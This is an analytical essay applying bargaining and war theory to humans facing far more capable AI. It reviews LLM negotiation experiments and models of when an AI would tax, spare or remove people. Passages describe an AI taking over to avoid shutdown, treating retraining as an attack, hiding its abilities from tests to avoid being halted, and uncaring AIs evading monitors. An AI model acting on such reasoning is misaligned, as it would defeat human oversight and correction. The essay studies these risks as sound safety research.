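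If S can read W's mind, W has a different advantage, because S will believe any threat W means to carry out. W doesn't need a sluice that opens by itself to make the threat credible. S will also believe W's sincere promises, at least until W has a reason to change its mind. But W can no longer bluff. In Sechser's model of the valley, a soft W kept 25 farms when S stood to lose a lot from war, because S couldn't tell it from a tough one. If S could read W's mind, it would ask for 90 farms and leave W with ten.

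Being readable may also reduce the harm when a threat is carried out. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob gives the AI agent that makes his decisions an extra goal, so that it gives exactly as much weight to preventing Alice from burning $100 as to preventing the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. She is just as likely to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is not harmed.

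For this to work, Alice has to trust that the agent really has the new goal, and the agent has to respond to both threats in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the second requirement in 101 scenarios. Instructing a language model to treat the two threats alike did not work very well. Extra training worked much better, as did a procedure that first rewrote the new threat as the old one and then asked the model to respond to the rewritten version.

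### Language models that bargain with each other

In several recent experiments, language models of unequal ability bargained over prices and contracts. These experiments measure skill at dividing a surplus, not the power to impose an outcome, because either side can refuse a deal and neither can take anything without the other's consent.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models acting as the buyer and seller of a supply contract. The two sides took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. In one set, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows how they divided the gains, with two matches between equals for comparison.

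| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 65% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 48% | 52% |

The more capable model got more in either role, partly by holding out longer as the seller. On average across the two roles, it took about 59% of the gains and the smaller model took 41%. Ability mattered more for the seller. Against GPT-5.2, using the smaller model lowered a seller's share by 14 percentage points and a buyer's by only three.

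*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between buyers and sellers when nine older models haggled over cars, electronics and houses. The average discount varied by at most 2.6 percentage points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but by up to 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

Most of these experiments use imaginary goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real ones. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of four parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold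 the same bicycle for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

But a model that is better in general does not always bargain better. Qwen3-Max, the most capable Alibaba model that Liang and Xu tested, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which language models usually lost to the two strongest negotiating programs that were not language models.

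Knowing what the other side wants isn't enough. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what their opponents cared about. The agents took this into account early and accurately, but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers influenced the final terms more than each side's priorities did.

Bargaining position mattered more than ability in Liang and Xu's experiment. They told each agent how much its side would lose from a delay. In matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67% of the gains when delay hurt the seller more, and about 26% when it hurt the buyer more. That difference of about 40 percentage points is more than twice the 17-point difference from switching which model was the seller.

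Some models don't make use of a strong bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house against copies of themselves, and varied how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal. These differences mostly had little effect, and the models often settled at the same end of the possible price range whichever side had the advantage.

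In Liang and Xu's experiment, any agent could guarantee itself zero by turning down every offer, but the weakest models sometimes did worse than this security level. When the least capable model from each company bargained with a copy of itself, 19% of the negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. This never happened when the most capable models played their own copies. The weak models had instructions to refuse such contracts, but they often misjudged how much a contract was worth.

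The people in Anthropic's market could not tell that a weaker agent was costing them money. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's results. In the ultimatum game, the weaker side does well because it resents a bad offer enough to refuse it, but someone who thinks a bad deal is fair won't resent it and so lacks that protection.

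## Whether the theory of war between states extends to far more capable agents

The AI agents in those negotiations had to accept a refusal. Several recent writers ask what would happen if AI systems could take what they wanted from people, and whether the theory of war offers people any reassurance. Fearon's argument that some settlement is always better than fighting holds even if the two sides share no values, but only if they would lose something by fighting. These writers disagree mainly about how long that would remain true as AI became more capable.

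### AI about as powerful as humanity

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have roughly human abilities, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with ours. Such systems would not need a government to fight a war. A swarm of identical copies or a large company run by AIs might fight one, and the result might look more like a civil war than a war between states.

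In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys a share d of whatever the two sides are fighting over. S then expects p(1 − d) from a war, so W can get up to 1 − p(1 − d) in a settlement. If an AI were certain to win, people could keep at most the share that war would destroy, whether that was 20% or a thousandth.

Goldstein leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger than people. Goldstein says that models of conflict don't apply to humans who step on anthills, because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows.

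Goldstein thinks there is a significant chance of war even between AIs and people of roughly equal power, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would fare in a war, no such war has ever happened, and researchers can't read an AI's strategies from its inner workings. Goldstein notes that this uncertainty alone need not cause a war, because both sides might make the same guess. But AIs and people may analyse evidence differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may assume that they can't lose.

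As in the valley, the two sides could then together demand more than there is to share, even if the AI had made no mistake. The AI could try to correct people's estimate by showing what it can do, but the demonstration might do serious damage or reveal how to stop the AI.

Goldstein also worries that AI may become more powerful very quickly. More data and computing power have improved AI fairly predictably, but particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may also speed up their own improvement. Such rapid growth would create the same commitment problem as in the example of the road through the valley, where a side that expects to lose most of its power may do better to fight now.

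Some of the things people and AIs would most want to bargain over, such as an off-switch, would change the balance of power. People could offer to give up the switch in return for a share of what the AI produces, but they would have no way to enforce the deal once the switch was gone. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, high ground that would give either Israel or its neighbour a military advantage. A compromise that let an AI improve itself a little would likewise strengthen it for the next negotiation.

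He also fears that a war would be hard to limit. Schelling argued that enemies often stop at conspicuous boundaries, which he called *focal points*, without agreeing to. Examples include a coastline or the use of poison gas. These limits work best when each side has something similar to lose, so that sparing the enemy's cities protects one's own. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might stand in the middle of human cities.

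Goldstein uses a game to illustrate the problem. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, limiting the war makes sense only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

The lack of focal points better explains why a war might escalate than why it would start. If both sides expected a total war, they would have more reason to settle beforehand. Fast growth and disagreement about the odds are the stronger parts of Goldstein's case.

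His remedies include better tests of AI capabilities and limits on how fast they grow. He also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, and borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing price lists for acts of war. Such a list might pair each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if AIs destroyed the city. These measures would make an AI more like a state, with borders to respect and something to lose. But a price list deters an AI only if people can still destroy the cluster.

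### Making trade worth more than conquest

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They start from a game in which people and AIs each decide whether to attack. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack, because either would stop it from pursuing its goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
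|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking is the equivalent of defecting. A peace treaty would not help, because if either side broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it against the winner.

A law against shutting AIs down might help a little. In a version of the game with such protections, people make AIs work for them, and an AI that obeys gets 1,500 while people get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from a war. But each improvement in the AI's treatment leaves people with less, so they have a reason to withdraw the protection later. An AI that expected this would have the same incentives as in the original game.

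Salib and Goldstein prefer contracts because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and the two sides can then make another. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each earns more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, which is more than a successful surprise attack would bring.

This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but this holds only if the parties are patient enough. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, even infinitely many trades are worth just 3,000. The patience required depends on how often the parties trade. If they trade daily, they must value a gain a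 year away at about 80% or more of the same gain today, and if they trade yearly, at 99.94% or more.

The game also gives the winner 5,000 and nothing afterward. But a victorious AI could keep using the land and factories it had seized, and the attacker's payoff should include whatever it produced with them. Trade protects people only if it is worth more to the AI than what it could do with their resources on its own.

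Even when trade is worth more than conquest, mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack should still attack first. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, a side should choose it only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will too. The required confidence falls to 50% at 6,000 and to about 17% at 10,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs legal rights could help by showing that people intend to trade.

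Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern groups with similar abilities, so they can't show what happens when one side is far more capable.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right that people have. Rights to copy or improve themselves could upset the balance of power, and a broad right to privacy could hide changes in it.

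### How capable is too capable?

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power. People can control weaker systems without offering them anything. Systems that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. Salib and Goldstein say giving such an AI rights would make no difference, since "we are dead either way".

They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to fall into this last group. It would need cheap weapons that left everything it wanted undamaged, and it would have to win before people could destroy those things out of spite. People might even build a system to destroy them automatically after a defeat. If that system worked, even an AI that was certain to win could lose things it wanted by fighting.

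People might also remain useful. An AI that was better than people at everything could still gain by leaving some work to them, as a master mason gains by employing a slower apprentice. Salib and Goldstein add that this depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it lacks computer chips, it can hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work, because people don't need chips to live. If it lacks energy, every person it keeps alive uses some of the energy it needs.

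Some people hope that a very capable AI would end an energy shortage, for example by developing fusion power. That would help people only if the AI's next shortage were of something they could do without. An AI with unlimited electricity might run short of land, which people also need.

An AI also doesn't need to be anywhere near all-powerful for people to lose most of what they have. Suppose people hold resources worth 100 to an AI. If it seized them, it would lose 5 in the fighting and another 30 because its trade with people would end. It would still gain 65, so people could keep at most 35 in a settlement.

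### The case for expecting a settlement

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, is more optimistic about very capable AIs. His exchange with the online commentator Wei Dai partly inspired Goldstein's paper, according to Goldstein's introductory post, *Will AI and humanity go to war*. Barnett argues that two sides with different aims usually do better by settling than by fighting. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* makes the same case from Fearon's theory, and adds that simple economic models assume people are completely misaligned with one another, yet don't predict constant war.

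Fearon's theory is a good answer to anyone who thinks different goals are enough to cause a war. It is less reassuring about the terms of the peace, because the settlement it guarantees may amount to the weaker side surrendering.

Barnett also points out that nearly everyone already lives among forces that could overpower them. The rest of society could easily rob a pensioner, yet pensioners live comfortably on their savings because the law protects what they own. He thinks laws could protect people in the same way if AIs collectively became much stronger than humans.

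But society is made up of people who mostly own property and expect to grow old, so they have a selfish reason to uphold the rules that protect pensioners. Such rules give weaker protection to a group that everyone else can single out. Settlers in the American South could take Cherokee land without putting their own farms at risk, and AIs might be able to take human property without endangering property owned by AIs.

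Barnett replies that today's AIs may be weak compared with tomorrow's, so they may want a rule that protects less capable agents in general. We know we will never become one of Hume's powerless creatures, but an AI can't be sure that nothing more capable will replace it. This gives AIs a reason to protect outdated AIs. They would protect people as well only if they could not easily write a rule that covered just AIs, or if nobody would trust them to stick to one.

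Another reason for optimism, from the economist Garett Jones, is that powerful people today generally prefer trading with the powerless to destroying them. *AGI and war* objects that they do so because human work produces most of an economy's output, so killing people destroys most of what a conqueror could gain. Advanced AI might change how much an economy depends on human work.

### Cheap to spare, cheaper to remove

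Barnett's last argument is that as people became less important, an AI would find it easier to get rid of them but would also have less reason to. Few people today have any motive to attack hunter-gatherers, who rarely stand in their way. But a stronger side can do great harm without any motive to attack, as people do to the animals in a forest when they clear it for farmland.

The bargaining model implies that if an AI is certain to win and doesn't need people, they can get at most what the AI would lose by removing them. If they need more than that to live on, they are in the same position as the villagers who needed 15 farms and could get only seven.

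One critic of Barnett's argument estimated that people would need more than 5% of the world's land even if everyone lived as close together as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre. At that density, 8.3 billion people would need about 6.4 million square kilometres, which is a little over 4% of all land, or about 6% excluding ice and barren ground.

The estimate is reasonable as a rough minimum. Bangladesh's population density already accounts for the farms that grow most of the country's rice. But the country's soil is unusually fertile, and it imports fuel, cotton and other goods that take up land elsewhere. Farming alone now uses about 44% of the world's habitable land. Better technology could reduce that share a great deal, though probably not at once.

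Land area is still only a stand-in for what an AI would compare. It would weigh how much the things people need are worth to it against the resources it would use to remove the people. Suppose an AI controls resources worth 1,000,000, people need land that would be worth 10 to it, and removing them would take resources worth 2. A purely selfish AI would gain 8 by removing them, even though the land is worth only 0.001% of what it controls.

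A slight concern for people would change the result. If the AI valued their survival at 9, removing them would cost it 11 in all, so it would leave them alone. The small cost of sparing people is therefore a good reason for hope about an AI that cares about them a little. For an AI that doesn't care about them at all, the cost of removing them matters just as much as the cost of sparing them.

Human land and energy would probably be most valuable to an AI early on, when it needed them to expand, and less valuable if it could later use resources in space. But people would also be able to do the most damage early on, before the AI had spread beyond their reach. They would be in the greatest danger if they lost that ability while the AI still needed their land and energy.

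Barnett expects AIs to add so much to the economy that people end up richer than if AI had never existed. That might happen, but people could also, like the café owner, prefer a settlement to a fight and still end up worse off than if AI had never existed.

### Whether an AI would keep its side of a deal

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would not keep a deal people made with it now, while they still have something to offer. In the essay's example, people could still shut down a young AI, but they agree to let it become superintelligent in return for its promise of a large share of the universe's resources.

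Nobody could punish a sufficiently powerful AI for breaking its word. People sometimes keep promises even when they could get away with breaking them. The essay argues that this is because an instinct for honesty was easier to evolve than the ability to judge exactly when a reputation was worth protecting. Training an AI is a different process, which the essay argues is unlikely to produce the same instinct.

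The AI might still want to bind itself, especially if a rival AI were about to destroy it along with everyone else. But people would need to know that it had done so. The essay compares them to someone buying a used car who can't tell whether it works. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing and the price is $8,000, buying makes sense only if the buyer is more than 80% confident that the car works. A salesman who sees that the buyer can't tell the difference will offer broken cars. Honest salesmen then lose business, and an honest AI would lose its deal with people in the same way.

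People could ask the AI to help them check, but they would then have to trust its tools. Even a sincere promise might not be enough, because the AI would change as it grew and might no longer feel bound by it, as most adults don't feel bound by what they promised when they were four.

Two superintelligences might be able to trust each other. Researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work wrote simple programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One, called FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and two FairBots always cooperate. People can't read an AI's mind this way. A very capable AI might read people's minds and know that they would keep their promises, but that would not help people trust the AI's promises.

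The essay's argument is convincing for an AI that is selfish, no longer needs people and has nothing to fear from them. Its claim that AIs won't value honesty for its own sake is a prediction about how training works, which bargaining theory can't settle. The historical evidence is also mixed. *If Anyone Builds It* cites European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist, but acknowledges that some rulers generously rewarded foreign supporters they no longer needed.

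Salib and Goldstein's contracts avoid part of this problem because neither side has to rely on one enormous promise. An AI that cheats on a small trade loses the lawsuit and its future business. These losses deter cheating as long as courts can enforce a judgment against the AI and it still wants to trade. Once neither is true, the AI is in the same position as the one in the essay and has no selfish reason to keep even a small promise.

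### If ants could talk

People don't bargain with ants, and a far more capable AI might treat people the same way. But people can't talk to ants, so the strength of the comparison depends partly on how much would change if they could.

Suppose a woman finds ants in her kitchen, and an exterminator would charge her 50. If the ants could understand her, she could threaten to call the exterminator unless they left by morning. They would leave, and she would save her money. The ants would be capitulating, but that is much better for them than being poisoned.

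Ants might do better if they could also make offers. They could look for leaks behind the walls in exchange for sugar, and both sides would gain. But they would also have to be able to keep an agreement, because if they took the sugar and returned to the kitchen a week later, the homeowner would call the exterminator.

None of these abilities increases the most she would pay them to leave. If she wants to build where their nest is, she will offer them at most 50 to move, even if the nest is worth far more than that to them. If a small robot can find leaks for less than the cost of the sugar, she has no reason to hire them.

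Being able to communicate can also make the weaker side easier to command. Enslaved people could negotiate and keep agreements, but their owners still found it more profitable to take their work by force. Dogs understand some of what people want and get food and shelter in return, on terms their owners set.

A stronger side may also refuse to employ someone who is willing and able to do the work if it can't fully trust them. Suppose a human engineer would save an AI 10 a year but had a 1% chance of sabotaging equipment worth 2,000. The expected loss is 20, so the AI would do better to leave the job undone.

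The most important difference between people and ants may be their starting position. People build AI systems, own the computers those systems run on, and have armies and courts, whereas ants never built the house or controlled its electricity. An AI would therefore probably have to pass through a period in which a conflict with people could do it great harm. The bargaining model still applies during that period, even if the anthill comparison eventually fits the relationship.

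### Which assumptions survive a large gap

The assumption that fighting is costly matters most, because an AI that could take everything at no cost to itself would have no selfish reason to bargain, even if the theory's other assumptions held.

| What the theory assumes | Does it survive a large gap? |
|---|---|
| The two sides don't need to share any values | **Yes.** Self-interest is enough, though an AI that cared about people might give them more than the theory predicts. |
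| They can communicate | **Probably.** A more capable AI should understand people better, even if they understand it less. |
| They agree about the odds | **Partly.** The AI's estimate should improve, but people may still overrate their chances. |
| Fighting costs the stronger side something | **Only while people can damage something it values.** The cost may become very small without reaching zero. |
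| Negotiating costs less than fighting | **Not always.** If removing people is quick and cheap, long talks could cost the AI more. |
| The weaker side can live on what it gets | **Not always.** People may need more than it would cost to remove them. |
| Power shifts slowly enough for new deals to keep up | **Not while AI is improving quickly.** It may hold again later, when people have less to bargain with. |
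| The two sides will keep their deals | **Only while the AI values its word, still gains from trade or fears punishment.** |
| Each side acts as one | **This depends on how each side is organised.** Divided people are weaker, but competing AIs might need human allies. |

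## Two formal models of humans facing a far more capable AI

Two recent models turn these assumptions into exact conditions. Thompson asks when a selfish AI would stop short of taking everything people have, and Mohseni asks when people would end up at least as well off as they were before AI. In both models the AI is S, the stronger side, and humanity is W. Thompson is more hopeful, mainly because people in his model always produce something the AI wants.

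### Four restraints on a selfish AI

Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. The AI does not care about their welfare. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and it will do better by stealing unless something makes theft worse for it than buying. Thompson starts with people who can punish theft and then weakens their position step by step.

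At first, people can take back stolen zinc and punish the AI by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power. The AI will buy zinc instead of stealing it if punishment would leave it worse off than buying, and if punishing it would cost people less than tolerating the theft. If a theft costs people 10 and punishment costs them 4, they will punish the AI, and it can foresee this. If the theft costs them only 3, they will let it go. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because preventing all of it would cost too much. An AI could exploit that tolerance by repeatedly committing thefts that each cost people 3. People who expected this would have a reason to punish small thefts too, but Thompson's model covers only a single theft.

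Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals. If it steals, people can move some of their production to the territory of another AI that takes less. The local AI can prevent this by skimming, which means taking little enough that people stay. It skims if it is patient enough to meet the settled bandit's condition,

δ ≥ (G − X) / (G − g),

where X is now its yearly takings from skimming and g its yearly takings once people have moved. With G, its takings from a theft this year, at 100, X at 60 and g at 20, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, skimming forever is worth 600 to it and stealing is worth 280.

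People are safer only if some rival AI takes less. Thompson suggests a rival might do so because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. AIs that colluded would give people no safer alternative, and Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or several models run by one company, might act as a single party.

In the third case, one AI dominates all the others and people have nowhere to go. The condition is the same, but here taking everything reduces what the AI can take later because people are left with little reason to produce more. A patient AI therefore taxes people instead. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might even limit its own powers, for example by capping its share, to encourage people to produce more. Nobody could enforce the cap, so the AI would keep to it only as long as it valued the extra production.

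This protects people from ruin but from little else. Thompson notes that, by the same reasoning, an AI that enslaved people would feed, educate and heal them as far as that raised their output.

Finally, Thompson considers an AI that has only one opportunity to take from people, perhaps because many other AIs are after the same zinc. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on. The AI then does better to pay in advance for future zinc, as Leeson's caravans did for rubber, if

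δ ≥ I/E.

Here E is what the AI gains from trade, I is what it gets by ignoring people and looking elsewhere, and δ accounts for the wait between payment and delivery. People don't need to organise this resistance, because anyone who stockpiled zinc would lose it. But it works only if the AI would leave people alone when it had nothing to steal, which it wouldn't do if it wanted the land under their farms.

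Thompson's payoffs don't quite match his claim that people fare worse in each successive case. People who sell on credit earn as much as they would in an ordinary sale, while people under the patient monopolist pay tax and get nothing for it.

He concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people have no credible sanctions and no way to leave, and the AI is short-sighted. If the threat of sanctions, the ability to leave, or the AI's concern for the future is strong enough, the AI won't take everything. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed the paper as a serious model in a debate that has few of them, but added that no single paper should be the final word.

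The worst outcome may be more likely than the need for three failures suggests, because the failures could have a common cause. An AI strong enough to ignore every government might also be strong enough to stop people from leaving, or to defeat the rivals they would flee to, in which case people would have to rely on its patience.

### Patience before and after a takeover

Patience also gives an AI more reason to escape human control. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that people might switch off. Suppose each period of operation is worth 1 to the AI, and in every period there is a 1% chance that people will shut it down permanently. It can remove that risk by taking over, but it would lose one period's value plus whatever resources it uses in the takeover.

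| The AI's δ | Value of staying under control | Value of taking over, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99.0 |

At a δ of 0.9, the AI would not take over even if doing so cost nothing. At 0.99, it would take over even at a cost of almost 49 periods' earnings. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes it look more attractive than it would be to an AI that might fail.

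The two models are consistent because they describe different stages. While people can still punish an AI or switch it off, its patience makes it more dangerous. Once the AI has escaped, its patience gives it a reason to tax people instead of ruining them, provided it still wants what they produce.

### The most that an uncaring AI would leave

Thompson says little about an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, though its activities might harm them in other ways, as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours. People might pay it to do less harm, but they would have to offer something it wanted, and an AI that could make everything more cheaply for itself would want very little from them.

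Mohseni's model covers this case and everything short of it. It depends on three fractions:

- The AI's *independence* is the share of its full output that it could produce without human cooperation.
- The *relative cost of conflict* is the damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a share of that full output.
- The *needed share* is the share of all resources that people must have to be as well off as they were before AI.

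People may need much less than all of the resources, because AI makes resources more productive. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, they need a tenth of the resources if each unit does ten times as much for them as before.

Suppose an AI would produce 100 if it had all the resources and people's full cooperation. If bargaining fails, it takes all the resources, but it produces only 90 without people's help (an independence of 0.9) and loses another 5 in the conflict (a relative cost of conflict of 0.05), which leaves 85. It would accept an agreement that gives people 12% of the resources, because it would produce 88 with the rest. It would give up at most 15%, because beyond that it would do better to fight.

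In general, the most that an AI with no concern for people would leave them is

(1 − independence) + relative cost of conflict.

People can be better off than before AI only if the share they need is smaller than this. The formula gives W's leverage as the AI's dependence on people plus people's power to impose costs. It closely resembles the divided valley's (1 − p) + c_S, except that the AI's dependence replaces W's chance of winning.

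The AI may have to leave people some minimum share so that they can keep working and running their institutions. The table assumes this minimum is negligible.

| Independence | Relative cost of conflict | Most the AI would leave | Share people need | Is there room for a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.01 | Yes |

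The AI's capability doesn't appear in the formula. An AI that became twice as productive would produce twice as much with people's help and twice as much without it, so the share it was willing to give up would stay the same. But greater capability may come with a lower relative cost of conflict and less need for people's help. If people can still do 5 worth of damage when the AI's full output has grown from 100 to 1,000, the relative cost falls from 0.05 to 0.005. If the AI has also learned to do nearly everything for itself, it is in the second row. In the third row, people still have a chance because they can produce 100 times as much with the same resources as they could before AI.

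Even in the first row, people depend on their ability to do damage. When the AI leaves them 12%, it produces 88, but it would produce 90 if there were no people. It agrees only to avoid a conflict, like a family paying a ransom. Mohseni reserves the word *mutualism* for arrangements in which each side does better than it would if the other did not exist. Between people and an uncaring AI, that requires the needed share to be smaller than the AI's dependence alone.

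### Why room for a deal may not be enough

An AI that would leave people up to 15% may still get away with leaving them much less. Mohseni represents its bargaining power by a number between 0 and 1, here called λ, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit itself. The two sides settle on the share that maximises

(people's gain)^(1 − λ) × (the AI's gain)^λ,

where each gain is measured from the disagreement outcome. At a λ of 0.5, this is the ordinary Nash solution.

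The table applies his formulas to the first row of the previous example, assuming that a conflict would destroy 80% of the welfare people had before AI.

| The AI's bargaining power (λ) | Share of resources people get | Their welfare, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 105% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 81% |
| Close to 1 | 1.4% | 20% |

People get the 10% they need only in the top row. When λ is close to 1, the AI leaves them barely better off than a conflict would, or gives them just enough to keep them working if that is more.

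People could therefore lose out long before the AI can do without them. Mohseni traces one possible path along which an AI's independence, its bargaining power and the damage it could do to people all rise together. If the AI doesn't care about people, they fall below their pre-AI welfare when its independence reaches about 0.34. If they kept enough bargaining power, they could stay above that welfare level until independence reached 0.67. Mohseni chose this path as an illustration, so these numbers are not a forecast.

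People also weaken their own position if they compete to supply the AI, as the mountain guides did when they undercut one another. Mohseni applies this to proposals for governing AI by controlling computer chips and data centres, a form of control that gives leverage only to those who have it.

In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls everything the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about the group at all. At an independence of 0.5, everyone else is already worse off than before AI unless the AI cares about them a great deal. Average human welfare could therefore rise while most people became worse off. The two groups fare differently because Mohseni gives the majority less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. With the small group's advantages, the majority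 would also do well at 0.5.

### Stopping while it is still possible

People who see their leverage disappearing may prefer to stop AI development while they still can. Mohseni models this choice with two periods. After the first, people can either halt development and keep the current terms, or let the AI become more capable and independent and then bargain again.

Suppose the current agreement gives people 60 and the AI 40. A later AI could produce 1,000, and both sides would gain if it gave people 70 of that. But once the AI no longer needed people, it would leave them only 10, so they halt its development. Compared with the deal that gives them 70, people forgo 10 and the AI forgoes 890. This is the commitment problem from the valley with the new road, except that here the declining side protects itself by stopping the change instead of starting a war.

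Both sides would gain if the AI could bind itself in advance to the 70. Mohseni argues that people should build the means to bind it while they can still halt, because any later arrangement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The arrangement would also have to constrain an AI that might by then be able to outwit whoever enforces it.

To halt an AI at the right time, people need to know how capable it is, but the threat of a halt gives the AI a reason to hide its ability. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to a highly capable AI, and tests catch 30% of attempts to hide ability. If the AI would certainly be halted when found out, it gains by hiding its ability whenever the burden of hiding is less than 70 on the same scale. Mohseni shows that an AI that shares people's goals would also hide its ability if it valued its own continuation in the same way. Catching an AI underperforming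 on purpose would therefore show people that it was capable, but not that it was hostile.

This result holds only if highly capable AIs are rare enough for people to trust a low score. If they were common, people would have reason to halt regardless of the test results. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, since such a rule gives every capable AI a motive to conceal its abilities.

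### How much care would have to replace leverage

When an AI needs nobody and fears nobody, people can keep what they need only if it cares about them. Mohseni describes its degree of care by a number α between 0 and 1. The AI then tries to maximise

(1 − α) × its own output + α × human welfare.

On his scale, human welfare before AI was about 0.63. An AI that can produce 100 by itself would give up 10 of its output by leaving people the tenth of all resources they need. It would get 0.63 of human welfare in return, so it prefers this to leaving them nothing only if 0.63α is more than 10(1 − α), which requires an α above 0.94. If the AI could produce 1,000, it would give up 100, and α would have to be above 0.99.

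The trend matters more than the exact numbers, which depend on the units for output and welfare. As the AI becomes more capable, it could produce more of what it wants with the resources people use, so it has to care more about people to leave those resources alone. If people keep needing the same share, the required α approaches 1, the value at which the AI cares only about human welfare.

Partial care can make cooperation harder than no care. In one of Mohseni's two-period examples, people halt AI development, at a loss to both sides, in 65% of the situations he considers if the AI has no care, in 86% if α is 0.8, and in none if α is at least 0.998. An AI with an α of 0.8 gives people excellent terms while it still depends on them, so they have more to lose, but it doesn't care enough to keep those terms later.

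Caring AIs may also lose ground to uncaring ones. An AI that leaves people 10% of its resources has less to grow with than one that leaves them nothing. Uncaring AIs will therefore spread unless they can expect to lose at least 10% of their resources as a penalty. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and confiscate 30% of what those AIs have, the expected loss is 15%, which is enough to keep them from displacing the caring ones. If monitors catch only 30% of them, the expected loss is 9%, and the uncaring AIs take over.

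The danger is greater if the monitors are also AIs, because fewer of them do their job as uncaring AIs spread. In the example with a 15% expected loss, the caring AIs recover only if fewer than a third of all AIs are uncaring. Mohseni concludes that monitors should come from outside the population they watch. His result assumes that AIs multiply according to the resources they keep, whereas today companies decide which models to copy and which to retire. He counts those decisions as a penalty too, so a company would protect people by reliably retiring uncaring models.

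### Where the models disagree

Thompson and Mohseni differ partly because they count different outcomes as good, so their judgements of the taxed villagers can both be right. The villagers kept 25 of the 100 sacks they could have grown, so their ruler stopped short of ruining them, which is all Thompson set out to show. By Mohseni's standard the villagers lost, because they were better off before the bandit came.

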